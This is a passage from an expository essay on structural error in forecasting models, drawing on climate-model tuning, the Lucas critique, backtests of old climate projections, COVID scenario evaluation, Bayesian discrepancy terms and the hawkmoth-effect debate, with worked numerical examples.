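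*Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?* (Knutti, 2008) takes T as 0.7°C and Q as 0.7 watts. A model with a sensitivity of 2°C then needs a forcing of 2.0 watts to match the past, and a model with a sensitivity of 4.5°C needs 1.3. If greenhouse gases contribute 2.4 watts in both, aerosols and other influences must offset 0.4 in the first model and 1.1 in the second. Both models match the observed warming, but the second predicts more than twice as much eventual warming from the same rise in carbon dioxide.

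*Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (Kiehl, 2007) found this pattern in real models. Total forcing from human activity differed between models by a factor of two, and models with higher sensitivity tended to have less forcing. Much of the difference came from aerosols, whose assumed cooling varied threefold. According to excerpts in *Kiehl (2007) on Tuning GCMs* (2007), a post on Climate Audit, a blog critical of climate modelling, the comparison covered nine full climate models and two simpler ones. Kiehl noted that the models reproduced the century's warming to within 25 per cent.

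Knutti thought it impossible to know whether each group of modellers had adjusted the aerosols to match past warming. But he thought it plausible that a model's agreement with past warming had influenced their choices about forcing data and about which uncertain effects to include. In the next generation of models, he found a weaker correlation between sensitivity and forcing, of about −0.5.

Aerosols block sunlight directly and also affect clouds, for instance by making them brighter. Knutti found that only 7 of the 23 models included this brightening. When the forcing in a simpler model was reduced by 0.5 watts to represent such omitted effects, the model no longer matched past warming. Restoring the match by raising the sensitivity would have required an increase of at least 2°C. Knutti thought the most likely explanation for the models' agreement with past warming was that the omitted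 effects were small, though if they were large, the agreement was partly spurious.

Forster, Andrews and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating adjusted forcing and model spread for historical and future scenarios*, repeated Kiehl's comparison with a third generation of models. A curve based on sensitivity accounted for 50 per cent of the variation in forcing in Kiehl's models, 24 per cent in Knutti's and 19 per cent in the new ones, where the relationship was not statistically significant. Several of the new models had a large forcing and warmed too much, so Forster and colleagues saw no sign that modelling groups had adjusted their aerosols to match the past.

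But when they kept only the models that matched the observed warming, the figure rose to 74 per cent, and the points fell almost exactly on Kiehl's curve. This follows from the energy balance, because once T is fixed and Q varies little, a model with a higher S must have a lower F. The same trade-off would appear among the models that pass even if every group had chosen its aerosols at random. The trade-off is not evidence of tuning, but because of it, passing the test is only weak evidence that a model's sensitivity is right.

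The pattern reappeared in the fourth generation of models. *Compensation Between Cloud Feedback and Aerosol-Cloud Interaction in CMIP6 Models* (Wang et al., 2021) found that models whose clouds amplify warming more also have stronger cooling from the effect of aerosols on clouds, and that the two offset each other over the historical period. In a blog commentary on the paper, Lewis (2021) notes that the link between sensitivity and this cooling is again much tighter in the half of the models that best match past warming. There it accounts for 78 per cent of the variation, compared with 26 per cent across all the models.

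Past and future warming do not depend on the same things in the same proportions. In one scenario that Forster and colleagues examined, differences in forcing explained 49 per cent of the disagreement between models about warming up to 2010. For warming up to 2095, differences in the strength of feedbacks explained the largest share, 42 per cent. *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback*, a study of the modelled twentieth-century temperature response, concludes that giving more weight to models that reproduce the twentieth century well cannot narrow the range of future warming.

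Comparing warming in the two hemispheres is a better test. Most of the century's increase in aerosols was in the north, so strong aerosol cooling should have held back northern warming more than southern warming. Wang et al. found that the observed difference between the hemispheres better fits models with weak cooling from aerosols and clouds, and therefore less amplification from clouds. The global average could not distinguish between the models because it combined the two effects.

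This doesn't undermine the finding that people caused most of the recent warming, which rests on patterns across space and time as well as on the global average. Knutti also showed that removing the correlation between sensitivity and forcing would barely change the projected range of warming by 2100. He argued that the correlation is unsurprising if modellers use past warming to constrain their models, as they openly do with simpler ones. That seems right, but a modeller who does this cannot also present the model's match with past warming as independent evidence for the model.

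### When people expect the policy

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips showed that British wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Other economists drew similar curves for price inflation. These curves left out how much inflation people expected, but some economists concluded from them that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting higher inflation.

Suppose inflation is

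π = e + 0.5(5 − u)

where e is the inflation that people expect, u is the unemployment rate, and all three are percentages. For decades inflation has averaged 2 per cent, so everyone expects 2. An economist who leaves expectations out will find that 3 per cent unemployment goes with 3 per cent inflation, and the data will fit very well.

The government then decides to hold unemployment at 3 per cent. In the first year inflation is 3 per cent, as forecast. If people now expect 3 per cent and ask for wages to match, inflation in the second year is 4 per cent. If they always expect the previous year's rate, inflation reaches 12 per cent by the tenth year, while the fitted curve still predicts 3 per cent.

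People and firms base their decisions partly on what they expect a government to do, so a change of policy changes their behaviour, and with it the equations that economists estimated under the old policy. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps warned about this in the 1960s, and Robert Lucas made the argument general in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Lucas thought the problem was seldom serious for short-term forecasting but fundamental for comparing policies, where a model has to predict a response outside its data.

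Later economists asked how large the effect is. Leeper and Zha argued in *Modest Policy Interventions* (2003) that some policy changes are too small to make people think the government is following a new rule, and that older equations can still be useful for such changes. In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2005), Rudebusch tried to explain why equations fitted to US data had often seemed stable although the central bank's behaviour had changed. He found that in plausible models with expectations, policy changes of the size that had occurred would have altered the fitted equations only slightly.

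An equation can also appear stable in past data when it is not. Lindé, in *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (2001), generated artificial data from a model economy in which he knew the critique applied. The effect was large enough to matter, but a standard statistical test usually failed to detect it in samples of realistic size.

Adding expectations also doesn't guarantee a better model. Estrella and Fuhrer found in *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models* (2003) that some models with forward-looking expectations were less stable across changes of policy than models that relied on past data alone. Economists can know that expectations matter and still describe them wrongly. So a reviewer should compare the proposed policy with those in the data. People have little reason to change how they form expectations when a central bank moves interest rates by a quarter of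 a point, as it often has, but they have a strong reason to do so when a government announces a permanently lower target for unemployment.

### Separating wrong inputs from wrong physics

Unlike a simulation fitted to past data, an old forecast could not have been tuned to match the observations used to check it. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compares 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with observed temperatures from each projection's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended.

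A climate projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to forcing or because the modeller guessed future emissions wrongly. So they scored each one twice. The first score compared projected and observed warming over time. The second compared warming per unit of forcing, using

implied response = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF

where ΔT is the change in temperature and ΔF is the change in forcing from human activity. This estimates how much the planet would have warmed by the time carbon dioxide doubled, had forcing risen gradually. A model with too much forcing and proportionately too much warming does badly on the first score and well on the second.

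On the first score, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, 4 were too warm and 3 were too cool. On the second, 14 were consistent. *Consistent* here means that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between model and observations includes zero, which is easier to achieve when the interval is wide. The paper therefore also gives a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. These are the median scores for some of the projections:

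| Projection | Warming over time | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Broecker, 1975 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The best-known case is the NASA scientist James Hansen's Scenario B, described in his paper as perhaps the most plausible of three scenarios. It predicted about 54 per cent too much warming, but its forcing grew 27 per cent faster than the best estimate of what occurred, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves about 21 per cent too much warming per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty. Part of that remaining gap arises because the models'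 figures are air temperatures everywhere, while the observations use water temperature over the oceans. This difference makes the models' trends look about 7 per cent too high.

The correction made other projections look worse. Manabe's and Mitchell's models assumed the atmosphere adjusts to forcing at once, which leaves out the time the ocean takes to absorb heat and so exaggerates the warming. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. The two omissions roughly cancelled, and the projected temperatures were accurate for 30 years. A model with compensating errors can therefore pass a test against future data. On the first score alone, Mitchell's projection would have ranked above almost all the others.

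In *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons* (2017), Wallace Broecker wrote about his own successful forecast of 1975. He had tried to explain why the planet had not warmed significantly despite the extra carbon dioxide, and had predicted that a natural cooling was about to end.

Some scores rose and others fell, so the average skill was 0.69 by both measures. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concluded that the study should increase confidence that current models are right for mostly the right reasons. The second score supports that conclusion for the overall response to forcing, particularly in projections made from the 1980s onwards. It cannot show that the clouds, ocean and other parts in each model are right, because a strong feedback and fast ocean mixing might also offset each other.

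The second score assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, which fails when forcing changes abruptly or levels off. Scenario C's forcing was roughly constant after 2000, so its low second score is weak evidence against Hansen's model, which did well in the other two scenarios.

Correcting an input is also fair only if the quantity being forecast has little effect on it. Global temperature barely influenced emissions over these decades, so it makes sense to correct the emissions when judging a climate model. Correcting the traffic in the fixed-traffic road model would be unfair, because traffic responds to journey times.

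### Scenarios that expired

Epidemic models posed a harder problem because the virus kept changing. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began work in December 2020, asked several teams to project the course of the epidemic months ahead under the same scenarios. A typical round had four scenarios, which combined two assumptions about one uncertainty, such as vaccine uptake, with two about another.

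In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response under uncertainty* (2023), Howerton and colleagues assessed the accuracy of nearly 1.8 million of the resulting national and state projections. They also checked how closely each scenario's assumptions had matched reality. On average, the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks before an unanticipated variant made key assumptions false.

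Epidemics can grow exponentially, so epidemic projections have no equivalent of dividing warming by forcing. Howerton and colleagues instead evaluated the projections separately for the periods when their assumptions held. In those periods, the combined projection of all the teams was consistently more reliable than any single model, and its ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should.

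The Hub's method of combining the teams' projections helped. Suppose one model puts weekly deaths between 1,000 and 2,000, and another puts them between 3,000 and 4,000. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 2,000 to 3,000, which is unlikely under both models. The Hub averaged the probabilities instead, so both original ranges remained possible and the disagreement between the models widened the forecast.

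The good results come from projections whose assumptions held, and a hospital manager could not know in advance how long they would hold. As a rough guide, if surprise variants arrived at random after an average of 22 weeks, a scenario would have about a 31 per cent chance of lasting 26 weeks. An unconditional forecast for the next half-year would have to include the possibility of a new variant, which would make its ranges much wider. The evaluation also shows that refining the equations for a known variant would do little to prevent the failures caused by unknown ones.

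### Designing a backtest that can fail

The modeller should hold back data from conditions that differ from those used for fitting. For the water company, this means summers with a hosepipe ban, or another town with few gardens. The test is still weaker than it looks if the modeller already knows what happened, because that knowledge may have influenced the choice of equations. A forecast published before the event avoids this problem, so it is worth archiving the code and inputs of every forecast. Reviewers can then rerun it with the inputs expected at the time and again with those that occurred.

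A test should also check predicted changes, because a model can track a growing quantity closely without explaining what causes it to change. If traffic grows by about 2 per cent a year, a model that extends the trend will be close to the right level in most years but will miss the extra traffic after a road opens. The planner should therefore compare predicted and actual changes after each past widening, preferably alongside similar roads that were not widened.

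Each part of the model needs its own test. The reviewer can feed observed inputs into one equation at a time and compare its output, such as evaporation or water age, with measurements. If two equations have large errors in opposite directions, a good overall fit should count for little, because the errors may offset each other. The whole model also needs a test, because feeding each equation observed values removes the feedbacks between equations.

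The most useful episodes are those in which the omitted part was active. A change of monetary policy can show whether expectations matter, and a new variant can show what an epidemic model lacks. But the episode may be too small or too poorly measured to settle the question. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet for a year or two, which offers a way to estimate climate sensitivity, but IPRC, a climate research centre in Hawaii, suggested that observations of an eruption like that of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 might not be good enough to determine it. Other models have few episodes to be tested on. A model of AI R&D automation is hard to backtest because AI systems did little of the research during most of the years for which there are data.

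Before running the test, the modeller should write down what result would count against the model. Otherwise it is easy to explain away a failure by blaming an unusual year or an unlucky input. For the fixed-traffic model, that result might be a rise of more than 5 per cent in traffic on widened roads, relative to similar roads, within five years. The modeller should also record every version of the model tried. If each of 20 worthless versions has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass.

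## Allowing for structural error in the forecast

A model can pass a demanding backtest and still have flawed equations, and people often need a forecast before anyone can build a better model. The forecaster can then estimate how large the error might be and shift or widen the forecast to allow for it. Statisticians have a formal method for this that works well for conditions like those in the data, but beyond them the result depends heavily on what the forecaster already knows about the missing part.

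### A term for the model's error

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, treat every measurement as a sum. In a slightly simplified form,

z(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + e.

Here x is the measurement conditions, such as the temperature or the date, and z(x) is the measured value. The model's output under those conditions is η(x, θ), where θ is the best values of its parameters. The *discrepancy*, δ(x), is the difference between the real quantity and that output, so it is the effect of the structural error on the output. The measurement noise is e.

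Noise and discrepancy need separate terms because only noise averages out. A meter that reads high today may read low tomorrow, but a model that overstates water demand at 30 degrees will probably overstate it at 31. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 and the discrepancy a standard deviation of 2. If an analyst tunes the model to the average of 100 measurements taken under similar conditions, the error is typically √(2² + 10²/100), or about 2.2. With 10,000 measurements it is still about 2.0. An analyst who left out the discrepancy term δ would report errors of 1 and 0.1 instead.

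Nobody knows the discrepancy δ in advance, so Kennedy and O'Hagan give it a probability distribution called a *Gaussian process*, which assigns probabilities to whole curves. The forecaster makes assumptions about how large δ tends to be and how quickly it varies with conditions, then estimates θ and δ together from the measurements.

### A machine with a hidden loss

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, show what happens without the extra term. In their model, a simple machine turns effort x into work η = θx, where θ is the machine's efficiency. The real machine loses some work to friction, and the loss grows with effort.

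Suppose the real work at effort x is 0.65x/(1 + x/20), so the true efficiency is 0.65. An engineer measures the work at evenly spaced efforts between 0.2 and 4, with noise of 0.01, and fits a straight line through the origin. Eleven measurements will typically give an efficiency of about 0.563, with a 95 per cent margin of 0.002 either way, and sixty-one will give about 0.565, with a margin of 0.001. Further measurements would shrink the margin around 0.566, which is 13 per cent too low because the fitted slope includes the average loss.

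A discrepancy term can help the engineer avoid this false confidence, but it makes the efficiency hard to determine. Raising θ by 0.05 and lowering δ(x) by 0.05x leaves the sum θx + δ(x) unchanged, so no measurement can separate the two explanations. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan found that a Gaussian process for δ gave correct predictions within the range of the measurements, but they recovered the true efficiency only when they also included realistic knowledge of the loss.

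Beyond that range, the forecast depends mostly on what the engineer assumed about δ. A Gaussian process centred on zero fades back to zero away from the data, so the forecast returns to θx with a wide range around it. An engineer who knows something about friction might instead assume that the loss grows with the square of effort. Fitting each version to the 61 measurements gives these forecasts:

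| Effort | Real work | Straight line, no discrepancy | Line minus a squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.39 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 4.33 | 5.65 | 3.89 |
| 20 | 6.50 | 11.31 | 2.71 |

The squared loss matches the measurements to within the noise, and it gives a good forecast at an effort of 6. At an effort of 20, both forecasts are badly wrong, in opposite directions. More measurements between 0.2 and 4 would not help much, because the squared loss is so close to the real loss there. So when a forecast includes a discrepancy term, a reviewer should ask what shape the term takes beyond the range of the data, and why.

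### Averaging over several models

Instead of guessing the shape of one model's error, a forecaster can combine several models with different equations. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, makes the case for weighting each model's forecast by the probability that the model is right:

p(y | data) = Σ p(y | Mₖ, data) × p(Mₖ | data)

where y is the quantity to forecast and the sum runs over the models Mₖ. The variance of the combined forecast is the average variance within the models plus the variance between their central estimates. If two equally credible models forecast 100 and 130, each with a standard deviation of 5, the combined forecast is 115 with a standard deviation of about 16. The disagreement between the models accounts for nine-tenths of the variance, and a forecaster who picked one model would have missed all of it.

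The weights assume that one of the models is right. If all of them are wrong, more data will usually push nearly all the weight onto whichever is least wrong. For example, if each new observation favours one of two models by 5 per cent, the odds after 200 observations are about 17,000 to one. The combined forecast is then no wider than that model's forecast, even though the model is wrong.

Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they all omit the same part. Suppose a typical model's error has a variance of 1, of which 0.36 comes from an omission that every model shares and 0.64 is specific to that model. Averaging ten models reduces the second part to 0.064 but doesn't change the first, so the variance of the average's error is 0.424. The average is then about as accurate as an average of 2.4 models with independent errors, and averaging a thousand models would raise that number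 to less than 2.8. An analyst who judged the average only by how much the ten models differ would estimate the standard deviation of its error at about 0.25, when it is about 0.65.

Climate models share errors in this way. Pennell and Reichler (2011), in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, compared the errors of 24 models and estimated that they were equivalent to only 7.5 to 9 independent ones. This is unsurprising, since research groups borrow code, use similar grids and rely on the same simplified formulas for clouds. Many models also leave out the same processes, as Knutti found with the brightening of clouds by aerosols.

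The British project UKCP09 faced this problem when it tried to estimate a discrepancy. It gave probabilities for local climate up to 2100 on a 25-kilometre grid, including changes in the temperature of the warmest summer day. Its global model had grid cells nearly 300 kilometres across at middle latitudes. To allow for structural error, the project measured how much its model differed from other climate models and used those differences in place of the unknown difference from reality.

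Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2015), in *An assessment of the foundational assumptions in high-resolution climate projections*, reject what they call the proxy assumption, that differences between models can be used to estimate how far a model is from the real climate. These differences cannot reveal an error that all the models share, and according to the paper, climate scientists acknowledge such errors in every current model. Frigg, Smith and Stainforth also see little reason to expect statistical processing of the output to correct these errors when the forecast goes beyond past conditions. They accept that the world is warming and that people are largely responsible, and object only to using the detailed local probabilities for decisions. UKCP09 included an estimate of structural error, which is better than assuming there is none, but the estimate is more likely to be too small than too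 large.

### A small error in a fish pond

A discrepancy term is easiest to choose when a small error in the equations causes a small error in the forecast. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that with nonlinear models it often causes a large one. They imagine a pond of fast-breeding fish, where p is the population as a share of the most that the pond can hold. The forecaster's model gives next week's population as

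4p(1 − p),

while the real fish follow

(1 − ε)·4p(1 − p) + ε·(16/5)·p(1 − 2p² + p³), with ε = 0.1.

Starting from the same population, the two formulas never differ by more than 0.005 after one week. Yet if both start at 0.3 and run on, they soon part:

| Week | Forecaster's model | Real pond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
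| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

In the forecaster's model, a small gap between two populations doubles each week on average, whatever caused it. At that pace, a gap of 0.005 grows to the pond's full capacity in under eight weeks. Making the equation twice as accurate would extend the useful forecast by only about one week.

Errors in the starting population grow in the same way, which people call the butterfly effect. Weather forecasters deal with it by running a model from many slightly different starting points and treating the spread of results as a probability distribution. Frigg and colleagues did this for the pond with 1,024 starting points, once with each equation, and sorted the results into 32 equal bins. The two distributions overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks but hardly at all after eight. By then, the forecaster's model gave almost no probability to the populations that were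 likely under the real equation.

They repeated this for 2,048 randomly chosen starting distributions. After eight weeks, the forecaster's probabilities were close to the right ones in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were about as misleading as in the first case. They call this the *hawkmoth effect*, a name Erica Thompson coined by analogy with the butterfly effect.

Even the four-week forecasts, which looked good, were unsafe for betting. In a simulated casino that set its odds from them, nine gamblers started with £1,000 each. Every round, each gambler staked a tenth of their money on events whose forecast probability fell within a given range, such as 1/16 to 1/8. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times their original money, though none knew more than the casino. If a model gives an event a 1 per cent chance, the casino might pay £100 for a winning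 £1 bet. But if the event happens 10 per cent of the time, each £1 bet returns £10 on average. The casino therefore lost heavily on supposedly rare events that happened more often than its model predicted.

### How general is the result?

The example of one pond cannot show that forecasts fail in general, so Frigg and colleagues turn to the mathematics of *structural stability*. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its behaviour intact. One could stretch a chart of all the original system's possible paths into a chart of the changed system's paths without tearing it. In 1966 Stephen Smale proved that some systems have no structurally stable system close to them. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who predicts with a nonlinear model should first argue that it is structurally stable. They acknowledge that they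 know of no rigorous proof that probability forecasts must go wrong without structural stability, and say only that their case is plausible.

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that structural stability is the wrong property to look at. When a system lacks it, at least one change alters the pattern, however small a change one allows. This doesn't imply that most small changes do so, or that any of them moves the forecast far, since the definition concerns shapes and doesn't measure distance. They point out that the solar system is structurally unstable, yet astronomers predict it extremely well.

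They also doubt that Smale's theorem can show how common instability is. There is a fraction between any two numbers, but a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fraction. So a theorem about which systems lie close to which others does not give the probability that a particular model is unstable. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, defends the relevance of stability to climate modelling but agrees that one has to be careful about saying that "most" systems are unstable. He adds that Smale's theorem allows for whole classes of stable climate models.

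The pond is a poor illustration of the theorem. The usual definition of structural stability for systems that move in steps requires each state to have only one possible predecessor. In the forecaster's model, populations of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84, so the definition doesn't apply. Nabergall and colleagues note that, under a broader definition, equations of this type are stable for many parameter values.

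Their other main objection is that the change to the pond's equation is arbitrary. They prove that adding a small enough multiple of any bounded function to a model like this keeps the one-step error below any chosen limit, so a rule that counts all the resulting models as "nearby" will include some that behave very strangely. They also prove that some polynomials with large coefficients are almost zero everywhere between 0 and 1, and argue that the pond example uses a change of that kind, which only looks small. So someone would have to show that scientists' actual errors resemble this one.

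That objection is strong against the general conclusion but weaker against the example. The population can't leave the range from 0 to 1, so it doesn't matter how large the added terms become outside that range. Because the model doubles small gaps whatever their source, many other errors of 0.005 would also ruin a forecast of the exact population by about the eighth week. But many nonlinear models don't amplify errors like this. The prey and predators in the earlier valley settle to a steady state, and a slight error in one of their equations moves that state only slightly. Omitting the predators altogether is a large error, so we don't need a theorem about small errors to explain why it matters.

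Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, call the case for the hawkmoth effect an argument by analogy, and maintain that many climate projections differ from the pond in important ways. Nabergall and colleagues add that climate modellers rarely see large changes in their results when they vary a model's structure a little. This is useful evidence, although such trials mostly vary things the models already include. Nabergall and colleagues also give examples where structure mattered a great deal. A climate model without the right chemistry on the surface of polar clouds would not have predicted the ozone hole. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, forecasts from a European weather model correctly brought it ashore near New York, while those from an American model sent it out to sea.

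In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) reject the criticisms. They restate their claim as a conditional: if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle its ability to provide probabilities that people can use for decisions. This is easier to defend than the 2014 claim that the slightest error compromises a nonlinear model's probability forecasts. But it still gives a forecaster no way to tell how large the errors will be or when they will appear. Lam observes that both sides accept that structural error is a real worry in some cases and disagree mainly about how many.

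### How far ahead the forecast holds

How much structural error matters in a forecast depends on how large it is compared with the uncertainty about the starting point. In the pond, suppose the forecaster knows the starting population to within 0.0005. By week eight, that uncertainty has grown to about 0.13, but the 0.005 error from the first week has grown to about 0.6, so the forecast is precise but wrong. If the forecaster knows the starting population only to within 0.05, the uncertainty covers the full range of populations the pond can hold within five weeks, and the eight-week forecast is so vague that the wrong equation makes little difference.

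A modeller can test how sensitive a model is to structural error by changing its equations to mimic the effects of known omissions. If forecasts from the changed versions diverge before forecasts from the range of starting points do, a detailed forecast beyond that time is likely to be overconfident. The lead time at which this happens depends on the model and the quantity being forecast, so it needs testing for each.

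Whether a forecast is good enough also depends on how it will be used. A four-week forecast of the pond is good enough for deciding whether to order fish food, but not for selling insurance against rare events. Some statements hold no matter how far ahead the forecast goes, such as that the population stays between 0 and 1. In the pond, the two distributions also began to look alike again by weeks 16 and 32, because each had spread into its long-run pattern. Frigg and colleagues warn against relying on this elsewhere, because similar equations may have different long-run patterns, and the climate has no fixed pattern to return to while greenhouse gases are rising.

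Averaging over starting points accounts for uncertainty about them, but averaging over many versions of the equations may not account for structural error. Frigg and colleagues object that nobody can define the set of all possible models or assign probabilities to its members in a way that isn't arbitrary. The set that a forecaster actually uses may also contain no accurate model. Bschir and Braunack-Mayer, in *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty*, a 2018 conference abstract, answer that modern statistics has more tools for model uncertainty than this objection allows, though they concede serious limits in climate science. An average of models is not guaranteed to give correct probabilities, but it can still be better than a single model, as it was for the epidemic projections of the US Scenario Modeling Hub.

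### Adjusting the output by judgement

When statistics cannot supply the size of the error, people have to estimate it using their own judgement. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) gives an example from the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel took the range that contained 90 per cent of the climate models' results for 2100 and judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. This raised the estimated chance of an outcome outside the range from 10 to about 33 per cent.

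For the highest emissions scenario, the models' range was 2.6 to 4.8°C of warming by the last two decades of the century. If the errors follow a bell curve, the experts' judgement implies a 90 per cent range of about 1.8 to 5.6°C, which is 70 per cent wider. The models' results have a standard deviation of about 0.67°C, and the experts in effect added what Kennedy and O'Hagan call a discrepancy, independent of those results and with a standard deviation of 0.92°C. They expected more error from what the models had in common than from the differences between them. Thompson and Smith remark that this adjustment swamps the thousands of hours of work spent refining the original range.

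The IPCC only widened its range, but a forecaster who knows which way an omission pushes can shift the forecast too. Suppose a utility's model forecasts that a town will use 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity a year in ten years' time, with a standard deviation of 5. The boundary chart shows three relevant omissions, and the forecaster records an adjustment for each:

| Omission | Adjustment | Reason | What would change it |
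|---|---|---|---|
| Electric heating replaces gas | +8 GWh, standard deviation 4 | Sales in similar towns | Two more years of local sales |
| Households respond to higher prices | −3 GWh, standard deviation 2 | Past price rises | A change in the tariff |
| Someone builds a large data centre | 10% chance of +30 GWh | One early planning enquiry | A planning application, or none by next year |

If the first two adjustments are independent of each other and of the model's own error, the central forecast without a data centre becomes 105 GWh, with a standard deviation of 6.7 GWh. With a data centre, it is 135 GWh. Keeping these cases separate is better than merging them into one wide bell curve, because use of about 120 GWh is unlikely in either. If the local cables can carry only 120 GWh a year, the chance of overload is about 1 in 30,000 under the original model and 11 per cent under the adjusted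 forecast. Nearly all of the difference comes from the data centre, so further research would help most there.

A forecaster can easily adjust for the same omission twice. In the machine example, the line fitted without a discrepancy gives exactly the right answer at an effort of 3, because its slope already includes the loss at about that effort. An engineer who then subtracted the full friction loss of 0.25 would make the forecast 0.25 too low. At an effort of 6, the full loss is 0.90, but the fitted line is only 0.39 too high. The right adjustment covers only the error that calibration has not absorbed. The forecaster can estimate this error by refitting the model with a crude version of the missing part.

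Adjustments also let people move a forecast towards the answer they wanted. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, studied more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies whose staff routinely altered a computer's figures. In three of the companies, the alterations improved accuracy on average. Large alterations tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it, and more often moved it in the wrong direction, which suggests that staff were optimistic about sales. These staff soon learned whether they had been right, but people who adjust a forecast for 2050, or the date a model gives for advanced AI, get far less practice.

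These results suggest a few habits. Forecasters should skip trivial adjustments and save their effort for omissions that could change a decision. If several people are involved, each should write down an estimate and a reason before hearing the others or seeing how the estimates change the total. The published forecast should include the unadjusted output, the adjusted output and the list of reasons, so that once the outcome is known, anyone can check whether the adjustments helped, and which ones.

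No list will include everything, so some of the allowance has to be for surprises nobody has named. Frigg and colleagues tried a crude version in their casino by never treating an event as less likely than some minimum. Two of the nine gamblers still made money when the minimum was 5 per cent, one did at 10 per cent, and none did at 20 per cent. The resulting figures are not true probabilities, because those for an event and its opposite can add up to more than 100 per cent. Frigg and colleagues leave open how people should use them to make decisions. But the minimum needed to stop the casino's losses is a rough measure of how inadequate the model is.

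### Leaving model land

Thompson and Smith use "model-land" for the imaginary world in which a simulation is perfect. Researchers may be working in model-land without noticing if they treat the share of runs in which something happens as its real probability, search for the one true value of a parameter, or assume that the model can simulate everything that could happen. Thompson and Smith argue that publishing a model's output at face value is an expert judgement that its structure is perfect, even if nobody intended to make one.

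They recommend asking what the team would do with a hundred times the resources. If the team would build a different model rather than run the present one more often, the present model's probabilities probably leave out an important source of error. They also suggest giving a simulated quantity a different name from the real one. For example, readers who see "The model's temperature in 2100 has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 5°C" may ask about the real temperature, which they would be less likely to do if "the model's" were left out.

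Thompson and Smith describe two ways to allow for structural error. When outcomes arrive quickly, as in weather forecasting, the forecaster can make many predictions, score them, and publish the forecast along with its record at each lead time. When the outcome will come too late to help, as in climate projection, the forecaster can only rely on expert judgement about how the model relates to the world, informed by how well it reproduces the past. Many forecasts fall between the two. With a ten-year forecast of electricity use, for example, the forecaster can score the first two years before someone has to order the cables, but not the full ten.

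Part of their essay claims more than the mathematics supports. They write that a model with a slightly wrong structure will, with probability one, fail to match the real system's pattern of behaviour, and that even its best probability forecasts will then be wildly wrong. As Lam explains, Smale's theorem does not concern probabilities. A model that fails to match the pattern may also still make only small errors. Their practical advice doesn't depend on this claim, because a forecaster who expects only moderate structural error still needs to measure or judge it.

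Sometimes the likely structural error is so large that it is best to set the forecast aside. Thompson and Smith worked with the START Network, a group of aid organisations that has 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money and how to allocate it. They found that heatwave forecasts for Pakistan were reliable enough to act on several days ahead. For some other hazards and regions, they expect forecasts to carry almost no information, and they would advise the network to decide on social, economic and practical grounds instead. An uninformative forecast would at least slow the decision, even if it came from the best model available.

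## Choosing between a simple model and a fuller one

Adding an important missing component to a model can make its forecasts worse, even when the component is real and correctly placed in the equations. The modeller has to estimate how strongly the component acts, and an error in that estimate can do more harm than the omission did.

### How a true variable can hurt

Suppose a utility forecasts a town's daily electricity use from temperature and is deciding whether to add wind speed. Wind draws heat out of houses, and the true effect of each extra metre per second is 0.3 megawatt-hours more electricity use a day. But with only one winter of records, the utility's estimate of this effect has a standard error of 0.5 megawatt-hours.

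On a day when the wind is one metre per second above average, a model without wind is 0.3 too low, which gives a squared error of 0.09. A model with wind is right on average, but its estimate of the wind's effect is typically off by 0.5, so its squared error averages 0.25. At two metres per second above average, both squared errors are four times as large, so the utility still does better without wind. In about 27 per cent of such winters, the estimated effect of wind would even have the wrong sign.

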